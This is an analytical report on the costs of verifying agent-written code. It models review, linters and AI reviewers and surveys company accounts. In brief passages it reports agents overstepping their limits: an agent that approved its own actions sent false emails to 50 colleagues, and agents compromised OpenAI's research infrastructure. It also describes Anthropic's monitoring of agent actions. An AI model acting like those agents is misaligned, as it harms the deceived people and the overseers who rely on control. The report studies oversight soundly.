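The AI reviewer costs $20 per change and catches a third of the logic mistakes. It also wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, and each flag takes ten minutes to examine. A human review costs $75 and catches 60% of the remaining logic mistakes and misunderstandings. Four-fifths of the serious misunderstandings are in the riskiest tenth of changes. People also review 100 randomly chosen changes from the rest each month, whatever the volume.

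| Monthly cost | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library set-up and upkeep | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Sound changes blocked by the library | $800 | $8,000 |
| AI review and its flags | $21,300 | $213,000 |
| Human review of the riskiest tenth | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Human review of the random sample | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Escaped defects | $73,300 | $769,900 |
| **Total** | **$117,400** | **$1,080,400** |

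If people reviewed every change and the team used no other controls, the total would be $131,000 at the lower volume and $1,310,000 at the higher one. The mix is about 10% cheaper at the lower volume and 18% cheaper at the higher one. But with the mix, ten times as many changes still cost 9.2 times as much, because the fixed costs are small. Most of the total is the loss from escaped defects, nearly all of which are errors the library doesn't cover.

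More rules become worthwhile as a team grows. Suppose an error occurs in one change in 1,000, and a rule against it would block one sound change in 500 and save reviewers no time. With the other numbers from the original illustration, the rule breaks even at about 10,300 changes a month, so it would lose money at a small company but could save money at a large one. As volume rises, the team can keep adding rules for rarer errors, so total cost need not grow quite in proportion to *N*, although errors that nobody can state in advance will still grow with *N*.

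Adding more AI checks to the same change can cost more than it saves. According to *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of an agent's work costs 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as leaving the agent unchecked. To recover that cost through computing savings alone, the checks would have to shorten the agent's work by 42% to 66%, but the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%. Checking a few selected steps came much closer to recovering its cost. The calculation leaves out the value of preventing defects, which could justify more checks in risky code.

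Figures from Entelligence, a software vendor, give a rough idea of how escaped defects increase with the volume of changes. Between February and May 2026, merged changes on its platform rose from 2,525 to 6,654 a week, while reverted changes rose from 10 a week to a peak of 37. Entelligence concludes that failures are growing faster than output, but the data fit roughly proportional growth at least as well. A constant revert rate would have produced about 26 reverts in the final week, and the peak of 37 is the highest of 12 weekly counts, which will usually be above the average. Reverts are also an imperfect measure, since teams repair many defects with a new change instead.

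### Cost per accepted change

Several writers propose judging the whole process by its cost per accepted change, so that rejected work counts as a cost rather than as output. Bhati adds up nine costs, including model use, test infrastructure, review, rework and incidents, and counts only changes that pass every required gate. *Cost per Merged PR* (Waselnuk, 2026), an article from the vendor Unblocked, divides the cost of tokens, tools, review and rework by the number of changes that merge and survive for a set period. *No Accidental Software* (Taylor, 2026) also includes later defects and a share of the set-up cost.

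Taylor's definition is the most useful for comparing constraints with review because it counts both set-up cost and later defects. A constraint would look almost free if set-up cost were left out, and a team could lower its cost per change by approving everything unread if later defects weren't counted. Taylor's central prediction, that standardising code for agents would make each verified change 10 to 50 times cheaper, is a hypothesis. Bhati treats how best to calculate cost per accepted change as an open research question.

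The acceptance rate alone can more than double the cost of each accepted change. Suppose each proposed change costs $10 in computing and $60 in review. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent changes. At that rate, each accepted change would cost $84. The cost would rise to $171 at the 41% found in *Merged, Not Measured* and to $214 at LinearB's 32.7%.

Part of that difference comes from who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* describes fixes to the project crewAI that stalled when an agent's account submitted them, although the same deletion merged under a human author's name. The agent's fixes did as well as the maintainers' own where the person running the agent could merge its work. A company could therefore halve its cost per accepted change by changing permissions, without improving the code.

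DX's *AI coding assistant pricing and ROI guide (2026)* puts the cost of AI coding tools at $200 to $600 per developer per month. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that daily users of Cursor, an AI code editor, merge 10.3 changes a month, versus 7.0 for their peers. As a rough illustration from these vendor data, dividing the monthly cost by 10.3 gives $19 to $58 per merged change.

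Each *extra* change costs much more. If Cursor caused the whole difference of 3.3 changes, each would cost $61 to $182. But daily users may have been more productive to begin with, and DX found a median gain of only 7.76%. On 7.0 changes a month, that gain is about half an extra change, so each extra change would cost $370 to $1,100.

Review probably costs more than the tools. Monperrus cites research showing that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. At $75 an hour, that comes to $1,200 to $1,800 per developer in a 160-hour month, or two to nine times DX's range for the tools. That multiple would be review's share of what Bhati calls the "verification tax", the ratio of checking and rework costs to generation costs.

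### Which numbers have real estimates

| Quantity | Available evidence | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume, *N* | The team's own records | Future growth |
| Review cost, *r* | About 48 minutes for a whole change, from Google's figures | How much of that a constraint would save |
| Defect rate, *p* | About one memory-safety vulnerability per 1,000 lines of Android's C and C++ | Rates per change, and for other classes of error |
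| Loss, *L* | A team's incident records | Only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisation tracks escaped defects |
| Catch rate, *d* | Benchmarks for AI reviewers | Human catch rates under normal and heavy workloads |
| Coverage, *g* | Above 99% for memory safety, judging by Android's Rust code | Comparable figures for a company's own rules |
| Set-up cost, *F* | Computing costs for agent-written rules and proofs | Staff time, especially for old code |
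| Upkeep and blocked changes, *M*, *f* and *c* | The team's records from similar rules | Hard to know before the rule is in use |

A team can narrow some of these gaps before it enforces a rule by running a draft of the rule on last year's proposed changes and having someone examine a sample of the changes it flags. This would give an estimate of *f* and a lower limit for *p*, since the draft may miss some errors.

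The loss *L* is harder to estimate, but the team can calculate how large it must be for the query library to pay for itself. At 500 changes a month, the library must save $14 per change to cover its fixed cost. With the other numbers from the illustration, it does so if an escaped unsafe query costs more than about $5,200. Managers who can't estimate the cost of a data breach may still be confident that it would exceed that amount.

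## What organisations with heavy agent use report

Several companies whose agents write much of their code have described how they check it. OpenAI gives the most detailed account, in which one team relied on enforced rules and on agents reviewing each other's work. Other companies kept more of their review of individual changes. Nearly all of them report how much code their agents produce, but few report how many defects reach users.

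### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, tests, CI settings and documentation. The project began in late August 2025, and after five months it had about a million lines and hundreds of internal users. By then, a team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day.

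The engineers could not have read all one million lines carefully. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, that would have taken 5,000 hours, and they worked only about 3,400 (1,500 changes at 3.5 a day is about 430 eight-hour days). Human review was therefore optional. Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised the code until they approved it. It often merged the result itself.

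The team used rules to keep the code consistent. Each area of the product has six layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface, and custom linters reject any dependency that runs against that order. Code can use shared services such as login only through a single interface. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault, so the agent can usually correct it without asking anyone.

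Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that with agents they need it early. OpenAI's project had about 300 changes a month, well below the 875 at which the query library in the earlier illustration broke even. However, Codex wrote the linters, and cheap agent-written rules lowered the break-even point in that illustration to about 313. OpenAI's changes were also large, averaging nearly 670 lines, so each had more chances to break a rule. The team also had no old code to convert.

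Early progress was slower than the team expected because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. The engineers first put all their guidance into one large instruction file, but it left less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. When written guidance wasn't enough, they turned it into a linter or another tool.

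It isn't clear whether these linters count as structural constraints. Lopopolo says the team enforces the layers mechanically, but also that few checks can block a merge and that agents write the CI settings. Lopopolo doesn't say in the account whether a person has to approve edits to those settings.

### Where the engineers' time went

As the agents produced more code, the engineers could no longer keep up with testing the application by hand. They gave Codex a separate running copy of the application for each change, along with a browser and access to the logs. An engineer could then ask for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did. Codex could also record one video of a bug and another of the application working after the fix. People still chose priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results.

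Clean-up also took a lot of time at first. The agents copied existing patterns in the codebase, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their week, removing what they called "AI slop". At the project's average rate of 17.5 merged changes per engineer per week, a day of clean-up comes to about 27 minutes per change. The team had made review before merging optional, but this clean-up took more than half as long as a review at Google, which takes roughly 48 minutes.

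Lopopolo says the Friday clean-up, which took three engineers 24 hours, didn't scale. The team wrote down principles, such as using shared code instead of writing new helper functions, and set agents to search regularly for violations. These agents open small corrective changes, most of which a person can review in under a minute before they merge automatically. Lopopolo doesn't say how many changes there are or how the engineers now divide their hours, so the actual saving is unknown. As an illustration, reviewing 100 changes a week at a minute each would take less than two hours. The hardest work is now designing the tools and controls that the agents use.

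The team merges quickly because, in Lopopolo's view, waiting holds up a lot of work and mistakes are easy to fix when agents produce far more than people can examine. High volume does make waiting worse, but it doesn't make every mistake easy to fix. That depends on *L*, the loss from an escaped defect. An engineer can repair a broken page in an internal product within the hour, but can't undo a leak of customer records.

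### Organisations that kept more review

A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, built its Grace platform with agents from the first commit. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, an article promoting a conference where one of the company's engineers was due to speak, says the team opened 3,478 pull requests in ten months. It merged 2,822 of them, or about 280 a month, which is close to the rate on OpenAI's project. Several agents review the changes in ten stages.

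The team merged 81% of its changes, compared with 32.7% of agent-opened changes in LinearB's data. The high rate doesn't show that the ten stages work well, because developers who direct their own agents and want the result have a reason to get each change merged. AAIF doesn't say how many defects each stage catches or whether the stages use different models, so the later stages may add little.

Principal engineer Austin Brown calls the remaining problem "comprehension debt". An engineer can now finish two days' work in two hours, but may not understand the code well enough to repair it at 2 a.m. The team then saves time on writing but takes longer to recover from a failure, which raises *L*. Ten stages of agent review don't help with this unless they also explain the code to someone.

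*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a change at Google Cloud's Office of the CTO that was too large for any one reviewer to understand. The team split it into smaller pull requests that depended on each other. One waited for a reviewer in another time zone, while others were approved and then conflicted with newer code. By the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. Smaller changes are usually easier to review, but these were of little use until all of them had merged.

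The team responded by adding linters and requiring agents to write tests. Each pull request now includes an AI-written summary of what it changes and what might break. Reviewers spend less time on style and more on the overall design. They can also approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays between time zones. Reviewers then don't have to check the change again, but the team depends on the tests to confirm that any last corrections are sound.

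Boonstra also reports approval fatigue among developers, who began clicking "Approve" by reflex when they had to approve a constant stream of small agent actions. This is a first-hand account of the habituation that Yu and colleagues inferred from review records, though Boonstra doesn't measure it. The team now has quiet hours without approval requests, which protect people's evenings but don't reduce the number of requests.

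More careful review of pull requests would not have prevented one incident, because it happened before there was a finished change to review. Boonstra had asked an agent for a new button while it was running in a mode that let it approve its own actions. The agent clicked the button to test it, connected to an old email agent that had no safeguards, and sent false emails to 50 colleagues. The team then added a policy engine that checks permissions before an agent uses any tool, and removed names and email addresses from its templates.

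### Agents that approve changes

Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells AI development tools, used to require human approval for every change to its largest codebase. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent now reviews and merges most of the 400 or more weekly pull requests by itself. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

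The 58% come to about 230 changes a week. Reviewing them at 48 minutes each would take about 185 hours, although the agent presumably gets the easier ones. Human reviewers may not have become any faster, even though the average is shorter. If the agent merged its share instantly, the remaining 42% could still take 26 hours on average, almost as long as before.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also lets AI approve pull requests. The company says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it releases code hundreds of times a day and that a merged change reaches users in 12 minutes on average. It argues that frequent small releases are safer because problems are easier to find and reverse. Such releases lower *L* for faults that someone notices quickly, but lower it less for silent ones, such as a missing permission check.

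The delivery company DoorDash uses AI review mainly to advise its engineers. Yarger and Rogal (2026), in *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, judge the reviewer partly by whether engineers change their code in response. According to ZenML's *Building a production AI code review agent with high engineer acceptance*, it does more than 10,000 reviews a week across 56 repositories. Each review takes about seven minutes and costs about $3, while Anthropic says a review by its own product costs $15 to $25.

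In the earlier illustration, an AI reviewer that cost $20 per change was worth using if more than about 1.3% of changes had a defect. At $3 per change, with the same catch rate and false alarms, the threshold would be about 0.26%. But DoorDash designed its reviewer to post only fairly high-confidence comments, so it may catch fewer defects than the one in the illustration.

Engineers at DoorDash accepted 60.2% of the high-severity and critical findings from its AI code reviewer. DoorDash warns that an accepted finding isn't necessarily a real one, and its audits found mistakes in both human and AI judgements. It built a benchmark, DashBench, so it would not have to rely on acceptance alone.

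Other companies give their reviewers narrow jobs. AAIF reports that Datadog, which handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, has a reviewer that looks only for reliability risks such as missing timeouts. Cloudflare has one agent that checks code against internal engineering standards and another that checks whether the instructions for agents are up to date.

### Anthropic's code and OpenAI's research tasks

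Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. People at Anthropic must either read a much smaller share of the code or read it much faster. The two figures don't show which of these is happening or how many defects get through.

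They are also a poor measure of how much useful work the code does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the rate on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical level, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Better models also require computing power and good ideas, so nobody should expect progress to grow in step with code. But the gap between 45 and 2 is a good reason not to treat code as a measure of progress.

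Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. This work includes more than coding, and "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, used one Claude model to study how people and AI carried them out, and used another to rate the degree of automation. The rating describes who did the work, so a task that Claude led could still contain mistakes.

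Anthropic also reports figures on how it monitors its agents' behaviour. One system checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. If people keep reviewing about 50 a week, their workload won't grow as agents do more work, but they will see a smaller share of the flagged transcripts. Reading only the highest-priority transcripts also reveals little about problems the system misses. These figures don't measure the quality of Anthropic's code.

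In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

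Researchers still have to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, a failed attempt is worthless, and the checker never makes a mistake. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves time if checking an attempt takes less than 83 minutes. Success rates vary greatly by task, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code for running models. For three-hour tasks, the limit would be 142 minutes for monitoring and 45 minutes for writing code, which leaves less time to check the work that fails more often.

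For OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company at the time used an AI classifier to judge task outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks may also be the hardest for people to check. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, so researchers also spent time on attempts that succeeded.

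By October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking would have to review 5.7 hours of agent work every hour, though much of that running time may produce nothing to review. The spending figure covers all agent use, so it doesn't show how much was spent on checking.

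The September report also describes a serious incident. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It lost research time during the pause and while teams adapted to the restrictions, and a task success rate would not include that lost time.

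### The reports side by side

The table covers the organisations with the most detailed figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Organisation | Volume | Who reviews | Enforced rules | Reported defects or incidents | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, internal product | About 1,500 changes merged in 5 months | Agents; people may | Layer order, file size, naming, logging | — | Clean-up took 20% of the week before automation; — since |
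| A Place for Mom | 2,822 of 3,478 changes merged in 10 months | Ten-stage agent review | — | — | Some two-day jobs now take two hours; — for review |
| Google Cloud, Office of the CTO | — | People, with AI-written summaries | Linters, required tests, permission checks on tools | Broken main branch; false emails to 50 people | — |
| Vercel, largest codebase | Over 400 changes a week | An agent alone for 58% | — | — | — |
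| DoorDash | Over 10,000 AI reviews a week | An AI reviewer advises engineers | — | — | — |
| Anthropic | Over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | AI reviewer on nearly every change | — | One in 47,000 agent decisions blocked | About 50 flagged transcripts a week go to people |
| OpenAI, research | 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day | Researchers direct and correct agents | Restricted training environments | Agents compromised infrastructure in July | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed help; — for hours |

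Nobody can calculate a defect rate from these rows, because the two incident descriptions omit the number of changes and there is no defect count for the projects that list one. The human-time column also has too little data to compare the time people spend on enforced rules with the time they spend on review.

### How far to trust these accounts

None of these organisations built the same product twice, once with agents and once without. Lopopolo estimates that OpenAI's product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. That implies about 4,300 working days by hand, with each engineer writing more than 230 lines a day. The median unassisted change in LinearB's data was 26 lines, so each engineer would have had to write the equivalent of about nine such changes a day. People would probably have written a shorter program, in which case the million lines partly reflect agents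 writing more code than people would for the same features.

Developers can badly misjudge how much AI tools speed them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current agents, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. METR (2026) raised a similar objection to a survey of Anthropic's staff, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. OpenAI found that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep access to agents for three months, but this finding has the same weakness because nobody had to make the trade.

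OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because when code is easy to produce, a lot of it is barely worth having. The studies across firms and GitHub developers also found that code grew much faster than finished work. Measuring success in lines of code would make a team's review problem worse.

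OpenAI's product and A Place for Mom's platform were both new, so their teams could choose an architecture to suit the agents and didn't have to bring years of old code under its rules. Google's broken main branch may be closer to what happens when a team adds agents to an existing way of working. Vercel uses agent approval in one of its oldest codebases, so the practice isn't limited to new projects, but faster merges don't show that the approved changes were sound.

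OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Vercel all sell AI tools and benefit if customers believe that agents can do more of the work. DoorDash and A Place for Mom don't have that interest, but DoorDash's account appears on its recruitment site and A Place for Mom's appears in publicity for a conference. Companies that tried the same methods and gave up are less likely to write about it. Outsiders can't easily correct for these biases because public benchmarks can't show how AI affects work inside a company, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, had to leave out most of its most informative evidence because the company redacted it.

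Organisations could be more open about defects. Meta published the incident and revert rates for RADAR, though its comparison was not a fair test. OpenAI keeps a public revision history for its models' mathematical results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set on October 6, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A similar history for a codebase would show how many faults got through and how long they lasted.

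Some faults would take years to appear, and after five months Lopopolo did not know whether a codebase written entirely by agents would keep a coherent architecture for that long. The linters can enforce the layering as long as the team maintains them, but they can't check whether the layers still suit the product.

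## Why firms accept code that nobody has checked

OpenAI made human review optional on one internal product, and at Vercel an agent merges most changes to the company's largest codebase by itself. This can make financial sense even if some of the unread changes are faulty, because review may cost the firm more than the faults do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic model of this choice in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The model covers any work that AI agents might do, but most of it applies directly to code. It contains no estimates from data.

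### What makes a task too expensive to verify

The model gives every task two costs. The first is the cost of having an agent do it:

*c*<sub>A</sub> = *H* / (*K* × *A*)

*H* is the task's complexity, *K* is computing power, and *A* is the stock of knowledge, including the firm's private data. Doubling computing power halves the cost. The second is the cost of having an expert verify the result:

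*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the expert's wage and *t* is the feedback delay, the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent. *S* is the expert's experience, which lowers the cost because it lets the expert foresee a result instead of waiting for it.

A firm uses an agent if *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the wage it would pay a person for the same task. It verifies the result if *c*<sub>H</sub> is below a budget *B*, the most that verification is worth to the firm. In the notation of the all-or-none rule, *B* is *d* × *p* × *L*, the loss a review is expected to prevent.

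Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop wants a program that issues refunds. A developer would take a day to write it, which would cost $600. With *H* at 1,000, *K* at 5 and *A* at 10, an agent can write it for $20. Customers notice wrong refunds after about five working days, when they check their bank statements. An expert who earns $600 a day and has an experience score of 20 can verify the program for 600 × 5 / 20, or $150. If 3% of such programs have a defect, a defect costs the shop $5,000 and the expert catches 60% of them, verification saves the shop an average of 0.03 × 5,000 × 0.6, or $90, which is less than it costs.

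| Option | Writing | Verification | Expected loss from defects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer writes it | $600 | — | — | At least $600 |
| Agent writes it, expert verifies | $20 | $150 | $60 | $230 |
| Agent writes it, nobody verifies | $20 | $0 | $150 | $170 |

The shop saves the most by using the agent and skipping verification. The model does not require a firm to verify work before using it, so agents keep working on tasks where *c*<sub>H</sub> exceeds *B*.

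A test that exposed wrong refunds within two days would cut the cost of verification to $60 and make verification worthwhile. Hiring a better expert might not help, because someone with twice the experience who charged two and a half times as much would bring the cost to $187.50. Catalini and colleagues call this problem "verification cost disease".

The formula doesn't describe ordinary code review very well. A reviewer can read the refund program in 48 minutes, for about $60, whether its faults would appear in a week or a year. Catalini and colleagues multiply by the delay because they regard the verifier as responsible for the work until the result is known, so their *c*<sub>H</sub> is closer to the price of a guarantee than to the review cost *r*. In this example, a $60 review that caught 60% of defects would be worth buying, even though under the model the task is too expensive to verify.

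### The verifiable share

Catalini and colleagues define the verifiable share as the proportion of all tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. Suppose agents can do 60 out of 100 kinds of task cheaply, and people can afford to verify 45 of those 60. The verifiable share is 45% of the 100, and agents do the other 15 without verification. The paper calls these 15 the "runaway risk zone".

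If computing power grew until agents could do all 100 tasks, the verifiable share would rise to 70% and the risk zone would double to 30. More computing power would then add no verified work, because it lowers *c*<sub>A</sub> but doesn't change *c*<sub>H</sub>. This is why Catalini and colleagues expect a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check. They measure the gap by subtracting the number of tasks people can verify from the number agents can do, which gives −10 at first and 30 later. They acknowledge that this gap can be negative even when agents are doing unverified work, so the size of the risk zone is the better measure.

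### Losses that fall on other people

So far the shop has paid for every defect itself. But if a faulty order page exposes customers' home addresses, the customers bear part of the loss. Economists use "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work passes its tests and looks useful until the damage appears.

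The firm still compares the cost of review with the loss it prevents, but it uses an *L* that is too low. With the earlier figures of $75 for a review, 60% of defects caught and a total loss of $5,000 per escaped defect, the threshold moves like this:

| Share of the loss that the firm bears | The firm's own *L* | Defect rate above which it reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $5,000 | 2.5% |
| 40% | $2,000 | 6.25% |
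| 10% | $500 | 25% |

Suppose that 4% of changes have a defect and the firm bears 40% of the loss. A review costs $75 and prevents an average loss of $120 per change, of which $48 would fall on the firm and $72 on other people. The firm won't pay $75 to save $48, so it merges the change unread. On average, the firm is $27 better off and other people lose $72, for a net loss of $45 per change, or $450,000 a month at 10,000 changes a month.

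Firms also have less reason to build constraints when *L* is low. When the query library saved reviewers no time, it broke even at about 2,333 changes a month, assuming that an escaped unsafe query cost $2,000. If the firm bears only $800 of that, the library breaks even at about 9,700 changes a month.

The size of the externality depends on the software. When a bug stops a company's internal reporting tool, its own staff lose time, and the company's *L* is about right. When the software holds other people's data or money, the company's *L* can be far too low.

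Catalini and colleagues add that verification helps firms that didn't pay for it. Once someone has designed a safe query type for Python, every Python team can use it. Each firm counts only its own benefit, so firms together invest too little in such tools. Buyers also can't easily tell verified software from unverified, which makes it hard for a careful vendor to charge more.

### Where future reviewers come from

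Experience *S* is not fixed. In the model, people gain it by doing routine work or by deliberate practice, and they lose a constant fraction of it over time. It settles at

*S* = (time on routine work + time on practice) / rate of loss

If developers spend 60% of their time on routine work, do no separate practice and lose 3% of their experience a month, *S* settles at 0.6 / 0.03, or 20, the score of the expert who verified the refund program. If agents do half of that routine work instead, *S* eventually falls to 10 and the cost of verifying the program doubles to $300. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because junior employees become experts by doing routine work. The first half of the decline, from 20 to 15, would take almost two years.

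The evidence covers only parts of this argument. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) showing that demand for entry-level workers fell in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer juniors now could mean fewer experts later, but the finding doesn't show that firms are running short of reviewers. They also cite an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025) in which people working with AI sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages than people in all-human teams. Juniors may learn less if they talk less to colleagues, though a count of messages is indirect evidence at best.

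Woodruff reports that at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. A shortage of such people would clearly hurt, but this finding only shows who reviews now, not whether their number is shrinking. Better evidence would come from tracking the same firms for several years and counting how many people can competently review each part of the codebase.

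The simplified equation also assumes that nobody learns from reviewing. At those firms, coding labour fell while review labour rose, so practice at reading code replaced some of the lost practice at writing it. If the freed 30% of developers' time goes to review, and an hour of review teaches half as much as an hour of writing, *S* settles at 15 instead of 10, and verifying the refund program costs $200. Juniors gain this experience only if they take part in reviews, which they can't do where the company lets only senior engineers approve agent-written code.

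Practice on simulated tasks could make up the difference, and Catalini and colleagues think AI will make such training much better. But they point out that if a simulation reproduces a task perfectly, agents can learn the task from it too.

### Whether constraints narrow the gap

Catalini and colleagues count verification as part of doing a task once the verification becomes measurable. In their example, a team writes a unit test so that a machine does the checking, and the expert checks only what nobody has managed to measure. A structural constraint has the same effect. Before the shop adopted row-level security, it might have learned of a missing permission check only when a customer complained. Now the database rejects the request, so the feedback delay for that fault is close to zero.

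The prediction of a widening gap therefore depends on the model's assumption that computing power grows while feedback delays stay the same. Under that assumption, the gap almost has to widen. The paper also shows that shorter delays raise the verifiable share, so the gap widens only if constraints and monitoring improve more slowly than the agents do.

Agents can also help with the constraints. They have written working linter rules for less than a dollar each in computing, and proofs far too long for anyone to read. In the model, computing power can reduce the cost of verification only if one AI checks another, and the paper penalizes this heavily because the two may share blind spots. A type checker or proof checker doesn't share an agent's blind spots, although people can still give it the wrong rule. The model therefore omits one of the cheapest ways to narrow the gap with computing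 power, which greatly weakens the prediction for errors that someone can state precisely.

It weakens the prediction less for other errors, because a constraint covers one class of error and the model classifies whole tasks. Suppose a new rule prevents a third of the expected loss from the refund program, reducing it from $150 to $100. A review could now prevent a loss of only $60, less than its $150 cost, so the shop still skips the review and the task stays in the risk zone. Constraints can therefore make unreviewed code much safer without increasing the share of code that anyone reviews.

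The definition also makes the theory hard to test. Verification that can be measured drops out of the category, so whatever remains is hard to measure by definition, and finding that people still struggle with it would not confirm a widening gap. A better test is whether the loss from unverified work per unit of output rises or falls, but few organisations record their escaped defects, so few could supply the data.

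Monperrus argues the opposite, that the marginal benefit of human review has already fallen below its cost. The paper is too generous in describing agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, since Anthropic's reviewer takes about 20 minutes and a model can produce different results on the same code. Catalini and colleagues would expect AI review to raise the share of work that appears verified while undetected faults accumulate. The disagreement depends largely on how many faults an AI author and an AI reviewer both miss, which neither paper measures.

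### How much code merges without review

Two sources from 2026 are often cited as evidence that teams have stopped reviewing. Faros found that teams merged 31.3% more changes without any review, by a person or an agent, when their AI use was highest than when it was lowest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review for 61.4% of agent-written changes. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that review became slower and stricter at the firms they studied. These findings can all be true because the measures differ so much.

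| Source | Changes covered | What counts as unreviewed | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faros | Merged changes at companies, nearly all submitted by people | No review by a person or an agent | Up 31.3% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub, merged or not | No recorded review | 61.4% |
| Chen and Stratton, as reported by Woodruff | Changes at 655 firms | No figure reported | Approval took 56.1% longer |

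The Faros figure is a relative increase, and the report gives no starting level. The share of changes merged without review could have risen from 10% to about 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to the number of unreviewed changes or to their share. Merged changes per developer rose by 16.2%, so if Faros counted changes and the number of developers was stable, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13% in relative terms.

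On the other hand, the figure may understate the decline in human review, because a change that only an AI agent has read still counts as reviewed. Agents reviewed 25% of the changes in this dataset, up from none in Faros' previous one.

The 61.4% figure comes from AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the part used here, which covers 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the changes, so the results depend heavily on how people use that product. The sample includes changes that were never merged, so 61.4% is not the share of accepted code that nobody read. Changes that a maintainer read and approved without comment are also counted as unreviewed.

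Most of the missing reviews come from projects where the sample contained only agent-written changes. About 74% of the changes in those projects had no recorded review, possibly because the projects have only one active developer or maintainers who seldom comment on anything. In projects where the sample also contained human-written changes, 28.9% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the human ones, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. How a project works therefore seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the change.

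Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a set of statistics on agent-written changes, avoids one of these problems by counting only merged changes. Of 230 such changes from May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, but these differences are imprecise because there were so few changes per agent.

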